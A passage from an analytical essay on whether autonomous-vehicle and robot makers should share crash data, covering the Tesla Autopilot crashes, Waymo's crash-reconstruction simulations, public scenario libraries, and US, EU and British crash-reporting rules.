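*Safety First* (Krompier, 2017), a law-journal article arguing for mandatory data sharing, opens with this crash. Krompier writes that Tesla used data from the car to improve how Autopilot detects objects such as a white trailer against a bright sky, and sent the new software to its entire fleet. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the update would probably have prevented Brown's death. But Tesla didn't give the raw data to other makers, so a competitor with the same fault would have to find its own solution.

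The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) describes a different kind of fix, in which the fleetwide update of September 2016 changed the driver interface and the warnings. Brown had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of his last trip, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. With the old software, up to five minutes could pass at highway speed before the first warning. On roads that Tesla classed as preferred, the new version gave that warning after two minutes, or three if the car was following another vehicle. After three warnings it switched off automatic steering for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. The investigators also found that Tesla had not designed Autopilot to identify a truck crossing the car's path, and their account of the update mentions no change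 to that.

On March 1, 2019, Jeremy Banner's Tesla Model 3 hit a truck that was crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida. Again the car went under the trailer and lost its roof, and the driver died. Banner had switched on automatic steering 9.9 seconds before the impact. The car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds, but at 69 miles an hour the first warning would have come after about 25 seconds, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. Earlier warnings can help a driver who has ignored the road for minutes, but Banner crashed less than ten seconds after switching on automatic steering. Tesla told investigators that the cameras had not consistently tracked the truck and that the camera and radar data never matched, as the car required before it would brake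 by itself.

Tesla engineer Chris Payne testified in 2021 that the company knew there could be cross traffic but had not designed Autopilot to detect it at the time (BNN Bloomberg, 2023). Silicon UK's *Tesla Faces Engineer Claims In Autopilot Fatal Crash Case* reports testimony that Tesla made no changes between the two crashes to address the limitations that contributed to the first.

A trial judge allowed Banner's estate to seek punitive damages, partly because Tesla had not modified the technology despite knowing the risk. The Florida Fourth District Court of Appeal reversed that order in *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner* (2025). The court called the features "state-of-the-art" and held that Tesla couldn't be liable for failing to provide technology that it had not advertised and that did not exist. The legal test was whether Tesla's negligence was as bad as criminal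 manslaughter, so the court did not decide whether a more careful company would have done more.

Rivals would probably have learned less from Brown's raw data than Krompier suggests. The images that investigators recovered from the camera contained nothing about the crash, and the log showed only that the car had not detected the truck. Investigators needed Tesla's own software to read even the log. The companies that the federal auto-safety regulator contacted didn't need Tesla's log to know that they had not designed the emergency braking in their own cars, through model year 2016, for crossing traffic either.

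The public investigation did reach other makers. Investigators recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers monitor drivers' attention better and prevent drivers from using these systems on roads they weren't designed for. The other five responded by describing what they were doing or planned to do about monitoring. Tesla never officially responded, though it sent investigators a diagram of its new warning times. It also argued that limits on where the system may operate don't apply to Level 2, because the driver decides where it is safe to use.

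Banner, the second driver, was also in a Tesla, so the lesson did not carry over even within one company's fleet. Tesla had the log from the first crash, controlled the software, and could update every car in under five months. It changed the warnings, but the car still couldn't reliably recognize a crossing truck. This weakens the claim that a company's own failures show it exactly what to fix, because the company still has to choose which cause to work on. Defenders of in-house learning can fairly answer that this was driver assistance from a decade ago, and that nobody retrained a driving policy on the crash as Waymo now describes. They can also say that sharing the log would not have saved Banner, since Tesla already had it.

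### What newcomers would have to repeat

The company with the most miles benefits most from learning privately. Waymo's project began at Google in 2009, according to Axios, and has driven more than 200 million miles autonomously. A small fleet driving 5 million miles a year would need more than 40 years to match that, and in the meantime its cars would meet hazards that Waymo's engineers dealt with long ago. Krompier adds that secrecy hides the problem, because outsiders cannot tell where a company's data has gaps.

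In 2016, for example, one of Google's self-driving cars sideswiped a bus in Mountain View, California. The company announced that its cars would expect buses and other large vehicles to yield less often, but it did not release the crash data. A newcomer could read about the lesson, but would have to find out for itself how much less often buses yield, and at what speeds and distances.

The reply is that the announcement may have been enough. A competent team that hears about a problem with buses can set its own vehicles to record encounters with buses, and recordings from its own sensors suit its policy better than Google's would. If Waymo is right that there is no substitute for a company's own driverless miles, a newcomer has to drive them anyway. With shared logs it would meet fewer surprises, but it would still have to learn how its own policy behaves in each situation.

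This reply is in tension with the economic argument. If failure data is so specific to one machine that rivals can't use it, sharing it should do the company little harm. If rivals could use it to prevent crashes, keeping it private leaves their cars more dangerous than they need to be. Sandhaus told Kelley that a company with crash data can much more easily train its AI to avoid the error, which points to the second possibility. The two claims could both be true, because the interviews suggest that much of what companies fear losing is knowledge about sensors, labels and unreleased prototypes. A rival could benefit from that knowledge without fixing any dangerous behavior. But this is a reason to keep only the design knowledge secret, not to withhold information about the hazard.

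Krompier proposes that companies be paid for what they share. They would hand over raw data but keep their algorithms, and other makers would buy licenses case by case or pay to join a common pool. The duty to share would end once self-driving cars had an acceptably low accident rate. In the example above, $4 million in license fees would put the company $1 million ahead again, and its rivals would have the data. Setting the price would be difficult, since the interviewees said it takes a long time to discover what a dataset is worth. A fee also would not reduce the risk of liability, and a company that fears a lawsuit over a recording may not want to sell it at any price.

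One interviewee's company was working on federated learning, in which each company trains a common model on its own recordings and shares only the improved model, not the recordings. The interviewee said that similar methods had improved healthcare algorithms by 30 to 40 percent. Hospitals can often agree on what a scan should look like, but carmakers would first have to agree on a model that works with everyone's sensors. Each company would also need to trust that others couldn't use the shared model to discover its weaknesses.

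## The case for sharing test scenarios only

A company can warn its rivals about a cyclist behind a parked van without giving them any video, labels or code. It only has to describe the driveway, the van and the cyclist's path precisely enough for others to rebuild them in a simulator. Supporters of this middle position want companies to share the situations in which their machines failed and regulators to require every maker's machines to handle them. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest building shared virtual platforms of crash-prone road situations, so companies can exchange safety knowledge while keeping their models private.

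Sharing scenarios also avoids the problem that companies record logs with different sensors. A laser scan from the roof of a car is of little use to a knee-high robot that only has cameras. A scenario gives the positions of objects, from which each company's simulator can calculate what its own sensors would detect. A required test can also raise the safety baseline directly, because even the weakest maker has to pass it before its machines may operate, whether or not it wants to learn from its rivals.

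Sharing only test scenarios would still reveal some secrets, since a scenario can show which events a company considers dangerous and where its software is weak. Removing the contributor's name would help, but if only one company runs delivery robots in a city, its rivals can guess who submitted the scenario.

### Writing a crash down as a test

Engineers usually describe a scenario in two files, one for the road and one for whatever moves on it. ASAM (2026), a standards organization for the car industry, publishes a free format for each. The road format, OpenDRIVE, attaches the lanes, their elevation, the markings and the signals to a reference line along each road. The movement format, OpenSCENARIO XML, defines actions, such as a change of lane or speed, and the conditions that trigger them, such as one vehicle coming within a set distance of another. ASAM released the current versions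 of both on May 19, 2026.

In plain language, the driveway scenario might go like this. A robot leaves a driveway and heads for the bike lane, which a parked van partly hides. When the robot's front is 2 feet from the lane, a cyclist comes out from behind the van at 15 miles an hour and rides straight on. The cyclist's start has to depend on the robot's position, because if she set off at a fixed time, a slower robot would arrive after she had passed.

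The author of the scenario then replaces the exact values with ranges:

| Parameter | In the crash | Range to test |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's speed | 15 mph | 8 to 22 mph |
| Gap between the van and the driveway | 10 feet | 3 to 30 feet |
| Robot's distance from the lane when she appears | 2 feet | 0 to 6 feet |
| Light | Dusk | Day, dusk or night |
| Pavement | Dry | Dry or wet |

Engineers call the version with ranges a logical scenario and each version with exact values a concrete scenario. Testing five values for each of the first three parameters, with every combination of light and pavement, would give 5 × 5 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 750 concrete tests. In the original crash, the cyclist covers the 10 feet from the van to the driveway in less than half a second, so a robot already rolling into the lane has almost no time to react. To pass the tests reliably, it has to slow down and look before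 she appears.

The two files don't define what counts as a pass. ASAM intends OpenSCENARIO XML for use with a separate test specification, while a related format, OpenSCENARIO DSL, lets engineers write checks and coverage measures into the scenario. For the driveway, the specification would have to require progress as well as safety.

ASAM also cautions that the same scenario won't necessarily produce the same result on different simulators, so if each company runs the test on its own simulator, a pass may mean different things for different companies. A shared scenario can also lack scenery, because ASAM leaves trees and buildings to another file format.

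### The scenario libraries

The University of Warwick's engineering group WMG and the company Deepen AI created the Safety Pool Scenario Database, the largest public library of these tests. University of Warwick's *Facilities and Equipment* reports that the database has more than 270,000 scenarios and over 150 member organizations. An interview with WMG's Siddartha Khastgir in *Safety Pool Scenario Database explained* (James, 2023) puts membership at more than 500, so the two sources may count members differently.

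Members can use the public part of the library freely but need credits for the restricted part. They earn credits by submitting scenarios, which Safety Pool scores for uniqueness and validity, and they can't buy access with money. Khastgir told James that the industry should not compete on safety. However, the credits don't seem to have attracted many submissions. Safety Pool's *FAQ* (2021) gave a total of over 250,000 scenarios, a year before the credit system opened to the public. Both totals are minimums, but they suggest the library has grown by less than a tenth in several years.

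Some of the library comes from real failures, though mostly those of human drivers. One collection uses STATS19, Britain's police records of road injuries, and others use insurance claims. Safety Pool's analysts look for patterns in these records, so a scenario may describe a common kind of crash without reproducing any particular one. Other scenarios come from recorded drives, or from experts who study a system's design and imagine how it could fail. Safety Pool's listed sources don't include companies' reports of crashes by their own automated systems. A member can keep its scenarios in a private library, and can earn credits for an unusual invented scenario without revealing anything that went wrong on the road.

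SUNRISE, an EU research project that ran from September 2022 to August 2025, tried to connect the existing scenario libraries. It had 21 main partners and a budget of €13.5 million, according to ERTICO, a European transport-technology partnership. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, describes the result as an online framework that lets users search many outside databases and assign the scenarios they find to simulation or physical tests. Users can find only the real failures that the connected databases contain, and while some of those databases use accident records, others use everyday driving.

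A successor project, SYNERGIES, has 28 partners and €18.6 million and runs until May 2027, according to ERTICO. Its platform went live in July 2026 with a shared space for scenarios and a marketplace for tools, according to Connected Automated Driving's *SYNERGIES Platform Goes Live* (2026). The project plans to include Safety Pool and databases from France and the Netherlands. Developers had built such databases in isolation, often within national or private projects and without common standards, according to CORDIS.

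### What carmakers pool through MITRE

The US Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) has persuaded direct competitors to share data, though not scenarios. It is a voluntary arrangement between carmakers and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which modeled it on aviation's ASIAS. According to NHTSA's *PARTS*, 13 carmakers, including Tesla, have contributed data since the partnership began in 2018, and the participants account for about 90 percent of new US vehicle sales. The federal government pays for it, all participants must agree on decisions, and a company may leave at any time.

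The carmakers tell MITRE which driver-assistance features each of their vehicles has. MITRE, the nonprofit that also holds the airlines' data, matches those vehicles with police crash reports. Every participant receives the combined results, and each carmaker also gets a private comparison of its vehicles with the rest. Government officials see only the combined results, according to MITRE's *Partnering to Advance Traffic Safety* (2025).

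For a study completed in January 2025, MITRE linked data on 98 million vehicles to 21.2 million crashes. Cars with automatic emergency braking had 49 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes. The reduction was 46 percent for model years 2015 to 2017 and 52 percent for 2021 to 2023. The pedestrian version reduced frontal crashes with people outside vehicles by only 9 percent. We can't tell from these numbers whether PARTS made the braking work better, since carmakers were improving it anyway.

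PARTS contains many real failures, including crashes that emergency braking should have prevented, but only as statistics. A carmaker might learn from its private comparison that its system prevents fewer crashes than average, but not that the system has trouble with cyclists coming from behind vans. MITRE says the current phase of research will look at relevant crashes that the systems did not prevent. If that work identified particular situations, an organization that carmakers already trust with their data could turn those situations into test scenarios without naming the company involved.

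### Fatal crashes as an exam

Waymo has used records of human crashes to test its own system. For *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues began with all 107 fatal crashes from 2008 through 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where the company runs driverless taxis. They obtained usable records for 92. They left out drivers of motorcycles and heavy vehicles, roads with speed limits above 45 miles an hour, and places where Waymo's map didn't fit the crash. That left 72 crashes. In some of these, Waymo's software could take the place of either driver, so there were 91 roles to simulate.

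An outside engineering firm used police reports, photographs, witness statements and any available data recorders to reconstruct how the vehicles had moved. Its staff didn't know the work's purpose or that it was for Waymo. Waymo then replaced one driver at a time in the reconstructions with its software, which had to detect the other road users through simulated sensors.

Replacing the original driver with Waymo's software changes the timing. If the driver was going 20 miles an hour over the limit, the software, which keeps to the limit, would reach the intersection later and might miss the crash. The team adjusted the starting position so that the two vehicles would still meet if neither reacted. They also made the other driver continue without braking or swerving, which made the test harsher than most real crashes. They ran every case five times and counted the worst result.

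In 52 of the 91 simulations, the software replaced the "initiator," the driver whose unexpected move led to the crash. It avoided all 52 crashes, but this was the easier part of the test because the original drivers had done things like run red lights or drift out of their lane. Software that obeys the rules and stays in its lane won't start those crashes.

The other 39 simulations tested how the software responded to someone else's mistake:

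- It avoided 32 crashes, 20 of them without any hard braking or sharp steering.
- In 4 it crashed less severely. All 4 involved a vehicle turning left across its path. In the best of them the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 miles an hour, and the estimated risk of serious injury fell from 11 to 0.7 percent. In the worst the risk fell only from 48 to 37 percent.
- In 3 another vehicle hit it from behind, much as in the original crash.

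Waymo's public announcement, *Replaying real life* (2021), said the system avoided or mitigated 100 percent of crashes, excluding those in which it was struck from behind. There were three such crashes, and including them lowers the figure for responders to 92 percent.

The blind reconstruction makes it harder to accuse Waymo of making the tests easy. But Waymo still chose the method, built the simulator, ran the tests and reported the score, and nobody outside the company can repeat the tests without its software. The simulated sensors performed at their average level, so the study didn't test what happens when they perform worse. The records rarely described other traffic, so the simulations mostly left out vehicles that might have blocked the view. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add that crashes caused by humans can't reveal every way an automated system might cause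 one.

The original drivers were also a weak benchmark, since every one of them had been in a fatal crash. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compares Waymo's software with a stricter benchmark, a model of a sober human who always has their eyes on the danger, which no real driver manages. In the 16 Chandler simulations where the software had to respond to an imminent collision, it prevented 12 of the crashes and the human model prevented 10. The software reduced serious-injury risk by 93 percent, compared with 84 percent for the model.

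A difference of two crashes is small, although injury risk was also lower with the software than with the human model in every case. According to the longer abstract on Waymo's page for the study, the model's driving is the same as the software's until the moment of danger. The comparison therefore covers only the emergency reaction, and the human model benefits from Waymo's cautious driving beforehand.

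Waymo's regular test set is much bigger, with over 13,000 scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022). One software release braked earlier than the previous one and had more simulated collisions as a result. It still met Waymo's acceptance criteria, which use a model of human behavior as the benchmark, and Waymo did no further testing. That may have been the right decision, but an outside examiner might have wanted to know more about the extra collisions.

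Other researchers are trying to make test scenarios more realistic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) introduces CrashSim, which generates test crashes based on how people behave in real ones. Real drivers brake harder as a collision approaches. In scenarios from two other generators, the other car mostly keeps accelerating into the car under test. A company that trained its system on those scenarios might prepare it for drivers who crash into it on purpose, when it mostly needs to deal with people who notice the danger too late.

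### What a pass is worth

Makers may tune their systems to a known test. A robot company could pass all 750 versions of the driveway scenario by making its robots stop whenever they detect a van near a driveway, but the robots would still hit a cyclist who came out from behind a dumpster. Scanlon and colleagues warn in their study that judging a system by the Chandler crashes alone would risk "overfitting the system design to these crashes." Partly for this reason, Waymo considers any crash it learns of for its larger collection.

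An examiner can make tuning harder by publishing the ranges but keeping the exact values secret, and by occasionally replacing the van with something else. Safety Pool already works partly this way. Its *Scenarios* (2021) explains that it stores ranges and leaves the choice of values to whoever runs the test. Khastgir describes algorithms that pick the values most likely to expose a failure. The examiner can also look for signs of tuning. If a system passes 98 percent of the published versions but 70 percent of new ones, its maker has probably tuned it to the published versions without fixing the problem.

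Preparing for a test isn't always bad. NHTSA recently added pass/fail tests of driver assistance to its consumer safety ratings, and in May 2026 it announced that the 2026 Tesla Model Y was the first vehicle to pass them, according to Awan (2026). If the tests cover a wide enough range of situations, a carmaker that engineers its cars to pass them has done what the regulator wanted.

A second objection is that passing doesn't prove general competence. Suppose a robot fails in 1 percent of all possible versions of the driveway scenario. It would have about a 5 percent chance (0.99^300) of passing all of 300 randomly chosen versions. So 300 passes in a row are good evidence that its failure rate at that driveway is below 1 percent, at least in simulation. But they are no evidence of how it behaves at a crosswalk, and nobody has a complete list of the situations it will meet.

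There is also no agreed way to judge test scenarios. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, found that the earlier reviews they examined all treated validating scenarios as a major challenge, because the field lacks standard measures of their quality and relevance. Khastgir told James there would be no "golden set" of scenarios for all systems, since each needs different tests depending on its design and where it operates. This complicates the promise of a common minimum standard. Because a robotaxi and a sidewalk robot can't be given the same tests, regulators would need a separate minimum for each kind of machine and each set of operating conditions.

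Supporters can reply that a test is useful even if passing it proves little, because a robot that hits the simulated cyclist isn't ready for that driveway. Regulators also don't have to rely on scenarios alone. For Britain's self-driving pilot scheme, officials review the company's safety case, inspect its operations on site, and test the system in simulation, on a track and on the road, according to Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads Operating Under the Self-Driving Pilot Scheme* (2026).

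The hardest objection to answer is that a scenario leaves out the perception error that often caused the failure. The Serve robot crashed into the Chicago bus shelter after its sensors failed to detect the glass. A scenario of that crash would contain a sidewalk, a shelter and a robot heading toward it. If the simulator treats the glass as a solid wall, or gives the policy the shelter's location, almost any robot will steer around the shelter and pass the test.

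Physical tests can catch some of these errors even when nobody knows the cause. After Joshua Brown's death in 2016, an examiner could have described the situation without Tesla's log, as a truck turning across the path of a car at highway speed. A track test with a dummy trailer could have shown whether the 2019 version of Autopilot braked for it. Tesla would probably have objected that watching for trucks was the driver's job, so a regulator would also have had to decide that the system needed to pass.

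A track test of the bus shelter crash would work only if the examiner used real glass in similar light. Someone who knew only that a robot had hit a shelter might use painted plywood. Serve could prevent that by adding one sentence about the cause to the scenario, but rivals would then learn what Serve's sensors can't see.

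## What must be reported, and what the public can see

No federal rule required Serve to write that sentence or report the Chicago crash. If a robotaxi had driven into the same bus shelter, its operator would have had to report the crash to NHTSA, the federal auto-safety regulator, by the middle of the next month, and anyone could have downloaded most of the report. Outsiders can learn more or less about a failure depending on the kind of machine and how much its maker is willing to reveal.

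### The federal crash order

NHTSA collects crash reports under its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. The latest version took effect on June 16, 2025. The order binds only the companies it names, currently 106, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, a filing to the White House budget office. A company must report certain crashes on public roads if the automation was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. So a company can't leave out a crash merely because the system switched itself off, or the driver grabbed the wheel, just before the impact.

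| What happened | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to a hospital for treatment | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| The vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| An airbag deployed | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A tow truck removed a vehicle, but none of the above | Report within 5 days | No report |
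| A lesser crash damaged property | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| A near miss, hard braking or a takeover | No report | No report |

The monthly reports cover crashes in which damage is likely to exceed $1,000, the automated vehicle was the only one involved, or the automated vehicle struck something. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's public guide to the data, explains that the rules are stricter for automated driving systems because they have more control over the vehicle.

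Before June 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and had to send an update within ten days. They also had to report every crash of an automated driving system, however small, and file a form each month even if they had nothing to report. NHTSA dropped the one-day deadline partly because its own staff often didn't follow up for several days. The agency says most companies contact it directly about a noteworthy crash anyway.

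NHTSA estimates that this reporting now takes companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. Some of the reduction comes from the lighter rules and some from better estimates, since the agency has five years of experience with the reports. It expects about 3,700 crash reports a year for Level 2 systems and 5,400 for automated driving systems, each taking two hours. The labor would cost about $2.4 million, or roughly $22,000 per company.

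Someone can fill in a form in two hours, but reconstructing a crash takes much longer. The firm that reconstructed the Chandler crashes for Waymo used photographs, witness statements and vehicle data recorders, none of which the order requires.

The order also needs periodic approval from the budget office, which last approved it in March 2023, for three years. In March 2026, NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* proposed extending a "currently approved" collection of information for another three years. In May, the agency asked for the "reinstatement" of a "previously approved" one in the Federal Register's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. The new wording suggests that the approval had lapsed. This could matter in a dispute, because nobody has to answer a federal information request that lacks a valid approval number. Most of the 14 commenters supported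 the extension but wanted changes, for example to the definitions of "notice" and "crash." NHTSA kept the order as it was and sent its request to the budget office, which makes the decision.

### What reaches the public file

Suppose a robotaxi, instead of a delivery robot, hits the cyclist behind the parked van. Its operator has five days to report the crash. NHTSA removes personal information, the day of the crash and the last six characters of the vehicle's identification number, then publishes the report in a monthly file. Anyone can see the company, the model, the month, the type of road and the fact that the car hit a cyclist.

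The operator may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential:

- **The software version.** Without it, an outsider can't tell whether similar crashes stopped after an update.
- **Whether the car was inside its operational design domain.** A crash outside it may mean that the car failed to recognize the boundary. A crash inside it means the system failed at something it was supposed to handle.
- **The narrative.** This is probably the only place where the van would appear.

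The fields stay hidden until the agency's chief counsel rules on the request. For years Tesla routinely claimed confidentiality for its narratives, while Waymo's were mostly public. Consumer Reports, in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, accepted that some technical details deserve protection but argued that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential.

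NHTSA still receives the hidden fields, so redaction affects rivals and researchers more than the regulator. But even the full report may lack detail, because a company has to file on time whether or not it has verified what happened. It must send an update if it learns something new about certain fields, including the narrative, but it doesn't have to look for new information. NHTSA expects updates to only 9 percent of Level 2 reports and 4 percent of the five-day reports on automated driving systems.

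The file is also a poor basis for comparing companies, because they don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive. If one company reports 40 crashes and another reports 10, the first may have driven ten times as far. Carmakers whose vehicles transmit data after a crash also hear about nearly all of their crashes, while those that rely on customers to call may hear about few. NHTSA warns that this difference makes the better-equipped companies look more dangerous.

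These weaknesses matter less for the order's intended purpose, which is to show NHTSA's investigators where to look. In May 2026 the agency opened an investigation of Avride's robotaxis in Texas after reviewing crash reports and video of several incidents, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). Investigators found that the robotaxis in the crashes had trouble changing lanes, responding to vehicles in or entering the lane ahead, and responding to stationary objects partly blocking the lane. A rival could build test scenarios from that list more easily than from the individual reports, but producing the list took an investigator with access to the video.

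The collision between Avride's sidewalk robot and Conor Shannon in Jersey City could not have appeared on that list, because the order covers only motor vehicles.

### Late and incomplete reports

A company's reporting deadline starts when it receives notice of a crash, so it never has to report a crash it doesn't hear about. Consumer Reports cites two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. Ford learned of one, in San Antonio, from a social media post two weeks later. It learned of the other, in Philadelphia, after a month, when federal crash investigators contacted it. Ford was already collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but it hadn't set up the collection to transmit information about crashes.

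Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to close this gap by requiring any company that is technically able to monitor its vehicles to identify and report their crashes, which would remove an incentive not to know about them. This would take more than two hours per report, at least for carmakers with millions of privately owned cars on the road. It would change little for robotaxi operators, since they already monitor their fleets closely.

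Tesla's cars transmit crash data, but the company filed many of its crash reports late. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit after finding that Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a follow-up letter to the company that September, lists more than 120 reports with possible delays. In some of them, Tesla said it had learned of the crash through an "internal data process review." The agency asked when Tesla had first heard of each crash, whether system outages or faulty communication modules had delayed the information, and whether customers had told the company about other crashes that it never reported. Tesla had until November 6, 2025 to reply. A company that doesn't answer such a letter fully can face fines of up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

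A late report can still help an engineer reconstruct the event. But the delay leaves more time for the same software to cause another crash, and video or witnesses may be gone by the time an investigator asks for them.

Cruise's failure was more serious. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her and stopped. The robotaxi then tried to pull over while she was underneath it, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA on time, but its first reports didn't mention the dragging.

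An engineer who read only those reports would have seen a crash that a human driver started and that a robotaxi may have had little chance to avoid. Cruise's software made its clearest error afterward, when it treated the collision as a side impact and decided to pull over. Cruise acknowledged this publicly in November, when it filed a recall to change how its 950 cars respond after a collision. A rival relying on the first reports would have missed the behavior it most needed to check in its own cars.

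California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. The state's utilities commission later fined the company $112,500 for withholding information. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for its incomplete reports, and in November it admitted in a criminal case to filing a false report and agreed to pay another $500,000. The fines came to about $2.1 million, very little for a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars a quarter. Losing its permits did far more damage, but a federal crash report alone can't make a company lose its permits.

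### The repository Congress has not created

The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (H.R. 7390), which Representative Bob Latta introduced in the U.S. House in February, would move crash reports for automated driving systems into a new National Automated Vehicle Safety Data Repository. Once the new rules took effect, the existing crash-reporting order would no longer apply to vehicles with those systems, but it would still cover Level 2 driver-assistance systems.

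The repository's biggest improvement would be a quarterly report of the miles each company's vehicles drove with the automated system on. Outsiders could then calculate crash rates, though the reporting requirement would end after five years. State regulators would also get access to the crash reports.

In other ways the public would learn less. Companies would have 30 days from the crash or 10 days from receiving notice of it, whichever came later, instead of five days from notice. The bill also has no equivalent of the monthly reports on lesser crashes. NHTSA expects those to make up 2,615 of the 5,425 initial reports on automated driving systems each year, or 48 percent. A substitute text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), would restore some of these reports by covering any crash that leads to a police report. Companies would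 also have to report whether the vehicle was outside its operational design domain.

Companies would have to summarize what happened, but they could claim that the summary is confidential. The bill would also stop states from requiring their own reports of the same crashes, unless the state rules were identical to the federal ones. Brooks (2026), a witness at a House hearing on an earlier draft, objected that the draft required less crash reporting than NHTSA already did, let manufacturers hide the details and left out incidents that didn't end in a crash.

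In a February session, a subcommittee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11. Its Democratic co-sponsor, Debbie Dingell, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against it, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). In June, the bill tracker Congress Docket listed that session as the latest action (*SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, 2026).

The committee's next vehicle-safety bill did not include the repository. The full committee approved that bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act (H.R. 7389), in May, according to ASA's *U.S. House Energy and Commerce Committee Passes Motor Vehicle Modernization Act* (2026). The table of contents of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026), dated two days before the vote, lists no repository. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) confirms that the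 committee left out all major provisions on autonomous vehicles.

A separate transportation bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would turn the reporting that NHTSA's order already requires into permanent rules for autonomous trucks and buses, and would commission a study of whether that reporting is adequate. The House transportation committee approved the bill 62 to 2, but the full House has not voted on it and probably won't before the new Congress begins in January, according to *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026). Meanwhile, existing transportation programs have an extension to December 11, according to *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11* (Obando, 2026).

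As of December 2026, the repository exists only in a stalled bill, which would have required NHTSA to write the repository's rules by September 30, 2026. Any bill that doesn't pass by early January expires. The trucking provision may have a better chance of returning, because the Democrat in line to lead the transportation committee wants to start next year's negotiations from the BUILD Act, Davis writes. The order remains the main federal source of crash reports.

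### California, Europe and Britain

California has for years required companies testing automated vehicles to report, within ten days, any collision that causes injury or property damage, and it posts the reports online. Its new reports on malfunctions and hard braking go beyond what the federal order requires. The repository bill would have ended only the state's separate collision reports, so California might have kept its reports on hard braking.

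The EU's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to report safety-critical occurrences to the authorities. The UN regulation of June 2026 similarly has manufacturers monitor their vehicles in service and report what goes wrong. The United States supported the regulation, but Covington points out that it has no legal force there unless NHTSA writes its own rule. Both the EU and UN systems cover more than crashes, but neither has an equivalent of NHTSA's monthly public file. European regulators may therefore learn about dangerous near misses that American regulators never hear about, but small companies in both places can learn more from the American file.

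Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates safety investigations from prosecution. It provides for inspectors who establish what happened in an incident without assigning blame or liability. It also makes it a crime for a company to give regulators false safety information or withhold information they need. An inspector can therefore tell the whole industry why a car dragged a pedestrian, while prosecutors deal with a company that hid what happened. Most of this is still planned, and the government aims to have the full system operating in the second half of 2027.

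### Robots outside traffic law

No American agency keeps a file of robot failures. What a company has to report depends on where the robot works and whom it hurts.

A warehouse employer has 8 hours to report a worker's death to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator, and 24 hours to report an amputation, the loss of an eye or an injury that requires inpatient hospitalization. It also has to log less serious injuries that need more than first aid. The robot's maker has no such duty unless it is also the employer, so the person who writes the report may never have seen the robot's sensor log and may not know which software version it was running.

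OSHA publishes the severe-injury reports with short narratives. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents in eight years of these reports. Most involved stationary robots, which often caused finger amputations and fractures. Mobile robots accounted for 23 accidents and mainly broke people's legs and feet. The true number is probably higher, because the reports exclude California and many other states that run their own workplace safety programs. Even a complete set of reports would be too small and too vague to retrain a robot's control policy, though designers could learn from it to keep a robot's wheels away from people's feet.

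Home robots fall under consumer-product law. A maker must tell the US Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning about a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or about an unreasonable risk of serious injury. Customers can post complaints in the commission's public database. In the EU, makers must report accidents that kill someone or seriously damage their health. If a robot drops a pan of hot water and nobody gets burned, these rules don't require a report unless the maker concludes that the event reveals a dangerous defect.

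Surgical robots have the strictest rules. A manufacturer normally has 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, about a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that would probably cause one if it happened again. The FDA publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) found 10,624 reports involving surgical robots from 2000 through 2013. About three-quarters were of malfunctions, 1,391 were of injuries and 144 were of deaths. In some cases, broken or burned pieces of instruments fell into patients.

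Those malfunction reports are the closest thing in any of these systems to a public record of robots' near misses. Surgeons steer these machines by hand, so most of the reports are about hardware rather than a control policy's decisions, which makes them less useful as training data. They also have the same weakness as NHTSA's file. The FDA warns that they may be incomplete or unverified and can't be used to calculate how often a device fails.

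Under these rules, a robot's maker can have hundreds of failures a day that it never has to tell anyone about:

| Event in the United States | Who must report it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
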